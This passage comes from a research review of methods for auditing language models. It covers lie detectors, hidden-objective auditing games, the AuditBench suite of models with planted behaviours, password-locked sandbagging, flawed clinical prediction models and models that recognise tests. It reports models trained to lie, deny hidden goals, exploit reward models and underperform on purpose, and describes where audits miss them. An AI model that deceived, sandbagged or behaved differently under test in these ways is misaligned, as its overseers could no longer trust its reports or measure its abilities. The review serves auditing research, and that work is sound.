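| Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.42 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned to lie (four versions) | 0.94–1.00 |
| Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-7B, instructed to lie | 0.88 and 0.80 |
| LLaMA-30B fine-tuned to lie (four versions) | 0.75–1.00 |
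| LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to lie (five versions) | 0.46–1.00 |

The detector was trained on a single model but also works on others, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why. Asking "Did you just lie?" was useless, because GPT-3.5 never answered that it had. Using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the answers alone raised the AUC for detecting agreement with a wrong suggestion from 0.42 to 0.74.

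The detector seems to respond to a disposition to lie more than to the lie itself. Its score correlated strongly (0.84 to 0.96) with how likely the model was to lie in its next answers. It gave false alarms for models told to lie that hadn't yet said anything false, and it missed lies when the model was told to be truthful afterwards. The detector may therefore suit an auditor who wants to know about a model's general honesty, but it gives less assurance about a model that tells one lie for a particular purpose and is otherwise truthful.

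### The same method on newer models

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the test on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They trained a new classifier for each model, using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as answers to 50 unrelated questions. When models were instructed to lie about trivia, the method generally worked better on more capable models.

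They also fine-tuned two Qwen models to produce 13 versions with a hidden behaviour that the model denies when asked. One version, for example, treats the user as a woman but claims to have no information about the user's gender. For the unrelated questions, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.50 on these trained lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of lies and honest answers correctly identified, so guessing gives 0.5.

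Part of that drop comes from the threshold for calling something a lie, which the researchers set so that about 1% of ordinary answers would trigger it. The AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell from 0.93 to 0.62, so the answers still contained a little information about whether the model was lying. The method also did badly when a model received the gender secret as an instruction, so fine-tuning may not be the main cause. The method may not transfer from lies about trivia to this kind of denial.

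Access to internals didn't solve the problem. Cooney and colleagues tried two probes, which are small classifiers applied to the numbers computed inside a model. On the models trained to lie, the probes reached median balanced accuracies of 0.52 and 0.65. The best detector, at 0.82, was another language model given the reasoning that the tested model wrote before its answer. This method can be used without access to internals if the service shows the reasoning. However, the researchers had discarded examples in which the reasoning showed no sign of the hidden belief, which made this detector's task easier.

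They did so because a model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may have come to treat that answer as true, in which case it isn't lying. The researchers examined seven existing families of models with planted behaviours and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. To check their own models, they set tasks that depend on the secret without mentioning it, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb shows whether the speaker is a woman. One of the two Qwen models acted on the secret in 78% of these tasks, and the other in 60%.

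### Searching for a hidden objective

A lie detector starts with a particular statement, but an auditor may not know what to look for. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues created that situation in their 2025 study *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train a language model by using a second model, called a reward model, to score its answers. The researchers taught a language model about supposed errors in reward models and trained it to exploit them, so that it pursued high scores instead of good answers. They also trained it to conceal this objective.

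Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only send queries. The first three teams found the objective, a result that *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) also reports. These teams' methods included searching the training data, using unusual prompts and examining the model with sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The fourth team did not find the objective.

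The game is limited evidence against query-only audits. Only one team was restricted to queries, and it lacked both the weights and the training data, so it is unclear which mattered more. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that needs no weights. An auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and the invented message may reveal what the training conversations were like. In later tests, this was one of the better tools.

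### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. AuditBench instead uses an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can start afresh each time. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety and quietly favouring Russia's interests. They trained each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

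The investigator could always chat with the model and set its system prompt. In most conditions it also had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right, so the scores are somewhat generous.

| Extra tool | Reads internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 35.5% |
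| Continuing raw text | no | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message | no | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply | no | 51.6% |
| Pushing internal activity towards honesty | yes | 22.3% |

For the three best tools, a helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results. Without the helper model, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator seldom used them well. In two-thirds of the runs where plain text continuation was available, the investigator never tried it.

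Tools that read internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by between three and four percentage points, partly because a tool can distract the investigator. For example, the honesty tool made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed up the false leads.

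Which tool works also depends on the behaviour. One group of models criticised AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The investigator discovered this in one run out of 16 with ordinary chat, in eight with sparse autoencoders and in 15 with the tool for choosing the reply's first words. Another group gave only positive feedback to users who seemed to be Anthropic researchers. Tools that read the models' internals didn't help here. When the models had to write the user's message, however, they invented users from Anthropic, and the investigator succeeded in 14 or 15 runs out of 16.

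These query-only tools require more access than most customers have, because an ordinary chat window doesn't let users continue raw text or choose the first words of a reply. The gains also came mainly from models trained on documents describing their behaviour, where text continuation succeeded more than 80% of the time. These models may simply reproduce text like those documents, which wouldn't exist for a behaviour that arose by accident. For models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

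### Hidden ability

Query-only methods have particular trouble with sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team fine-tuned five models. Two did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were decoys that did not sandbag but had odd, harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models.

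Using prompts, transcripts and probes, that team classified one model out of five correctly. It missed one sandbagger and misclassified all three decoys as sandbaggers. The probes were more informative than the transcripts, but they also responded to the decoys' habits. In a second phase, the team could train the models and classified two out of five correctly, below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

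The sandbaggers were hardest to detect when they had learned to imitate the answers of a weaker model. If the imitation were perfect, no query without the password could distinguish the two. Training on a single correct demonstration from the relevant test restored every sandbagger to its full performance. But some honest models also improved, so the method was better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. That may be enough for an evaluator who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be.

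### Planted flaws in medical models

Query-only audits do much better on small models that weren't trained to hide anything. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict outcomes for stroke patients from 25 inputs, such as age and blood pressure. They then made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. Some copies subtracted 1 from the log-odds for a subgroup of patients, which would lower a 50% risk to 27%. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor or added an implausible jump in predicted risk at some age or blood pressure.

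GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times, seeing only its predictions, and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It also wrote a simple formula to imitate each model. Seeing the weights hardly improved the formulas. For the two networks tested both ways, the formulas accounted for 95.1% of the variation in predictions with the weights and 94.7% without them.

The audits also produced many false or trivial alarms. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check Liu and Yang had specified in advance. Most of those were real but small jumps, though 15% of the 1,089 weren't in the model at all. A script written for the task found all 24 flaws, but the people who wrote it knew which kinds to look for. The conditions were also unusually favourable, since each query returned an exact number and there were only 25 inputs to vary, whereas a chatbot accepts any text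 and returns a sampled reply.

### Are planted behaviours like natural ones?

Nearly all this evidence comes from behaviours that researchers planted, because otherwise they couldn't check whether an audit had found the right answer. But auditors mainly want to find behaviours that nobody intended, and these may differ from the planted ones as much as an unfamiliar classifier differs from a metamodel's reference models.

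It isn't clear whether planted behaviours make audits look too easy or too hard. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and recognisable part of a model, so a planted behaviour may be easier to audit than one that emerged gradually. Taylor and colleagues suspect that their sandbaggers may be harder to detect than accidental ones, because training them directly to underperform left no reasoning for auditors to read. But they also warn that a password-locked model's abilities may be easier to elicit than those of a model that underperforms for its own reasons.

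Small choices in how a behaviour is planted can also change an audit's result. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of models with planted racial or gender biases in medical settings. The more often a model stated its bias, the more often an auditor with query-only tools found it (correlation 0.79). A benchmark made of models that often state their biases would therefore overstate how well query-only methods work. Varying the training, as AuditBench does, shows how much results depend on it, but can't show which kind of training produces faults most like unintended ones.

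### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises tests could distort an audit even if the planted behaviours were realistic. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful advice in 10% of real conversations about medicines, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the auditor's prompts as tests, the auditor will measure a failure rate of 2%.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough recent measurement of this ability in *EvalDetectBench*. For each of 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, they asked 12 models up to five questions, such as whether the transcript seemed to serve a real task or to measure performance. A transcript's score was the share of a model's answers that pointed to a test. The AUC for telling tests from real use ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model in each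 family of closed models did best.

These figures depend on how they were measured. The choice of questions could change a model's AUC by up to 0.08. All the models also rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, so the mix of transcripts could alter the ranking. In one comparison, about half of the models' answers about real coding sessions classed them as tests. The questions themselves may have prompted those answers, so this result doesn't show how often models class a session as a test when nobody asks.

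Models sometimes say, without being prompted, that they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 did so in roughly 9% of transcripts in one of Anthropic's alignment evaluations. It probably recognised the test more often than that, since a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several experiments. In one, altering models' internal signs of test awareness changed their safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another, adding or removing remarks about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. A third found that such remarks had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models.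 An auditor therefore can't assume that a model that recognises tests is hiding something, or apply a standard correction to its measured failure rate.

### Is query access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. Access to the weights lets them search for harmful inputs more efficiently, study the model's internals and fine-tune it. Documentation and training data also help them decide where to look for problems.

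*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for queries because they work on any system, whatever its architecture, and because the answers show what the system does, whereas an interpretation of its internals might be wrong. The paper treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit but not as sufficient for every purpose, so the two positions are closer than their titles suggest.

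Query-only methods compared better with methods that use a model's internals than might be expected, mostly because current tools for reading internals are limited. The best tools in AuditBench needed no internals, access to the weights hardly helped with the stroke models, and probes were little better than unrelated questions at detecting models trained to lie. An auditor with the weights can still send every query that an outsider can, and so has at least as much evidence available, though the extra access sometimes distracts the auditor. On AuditBench's hardest models, a query-only tool that matches the others still fails most of the time.

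The clearest gains from deeper access came from training the model and, probably, from reading its training data. Auditors could do some of this without access to the weights. A developer could let an auditor use its fine-tuning service to train the model on a few correct demonstrations and then test the result. That training would have been enough to restore the full performance of Taylor's sandbagging models.
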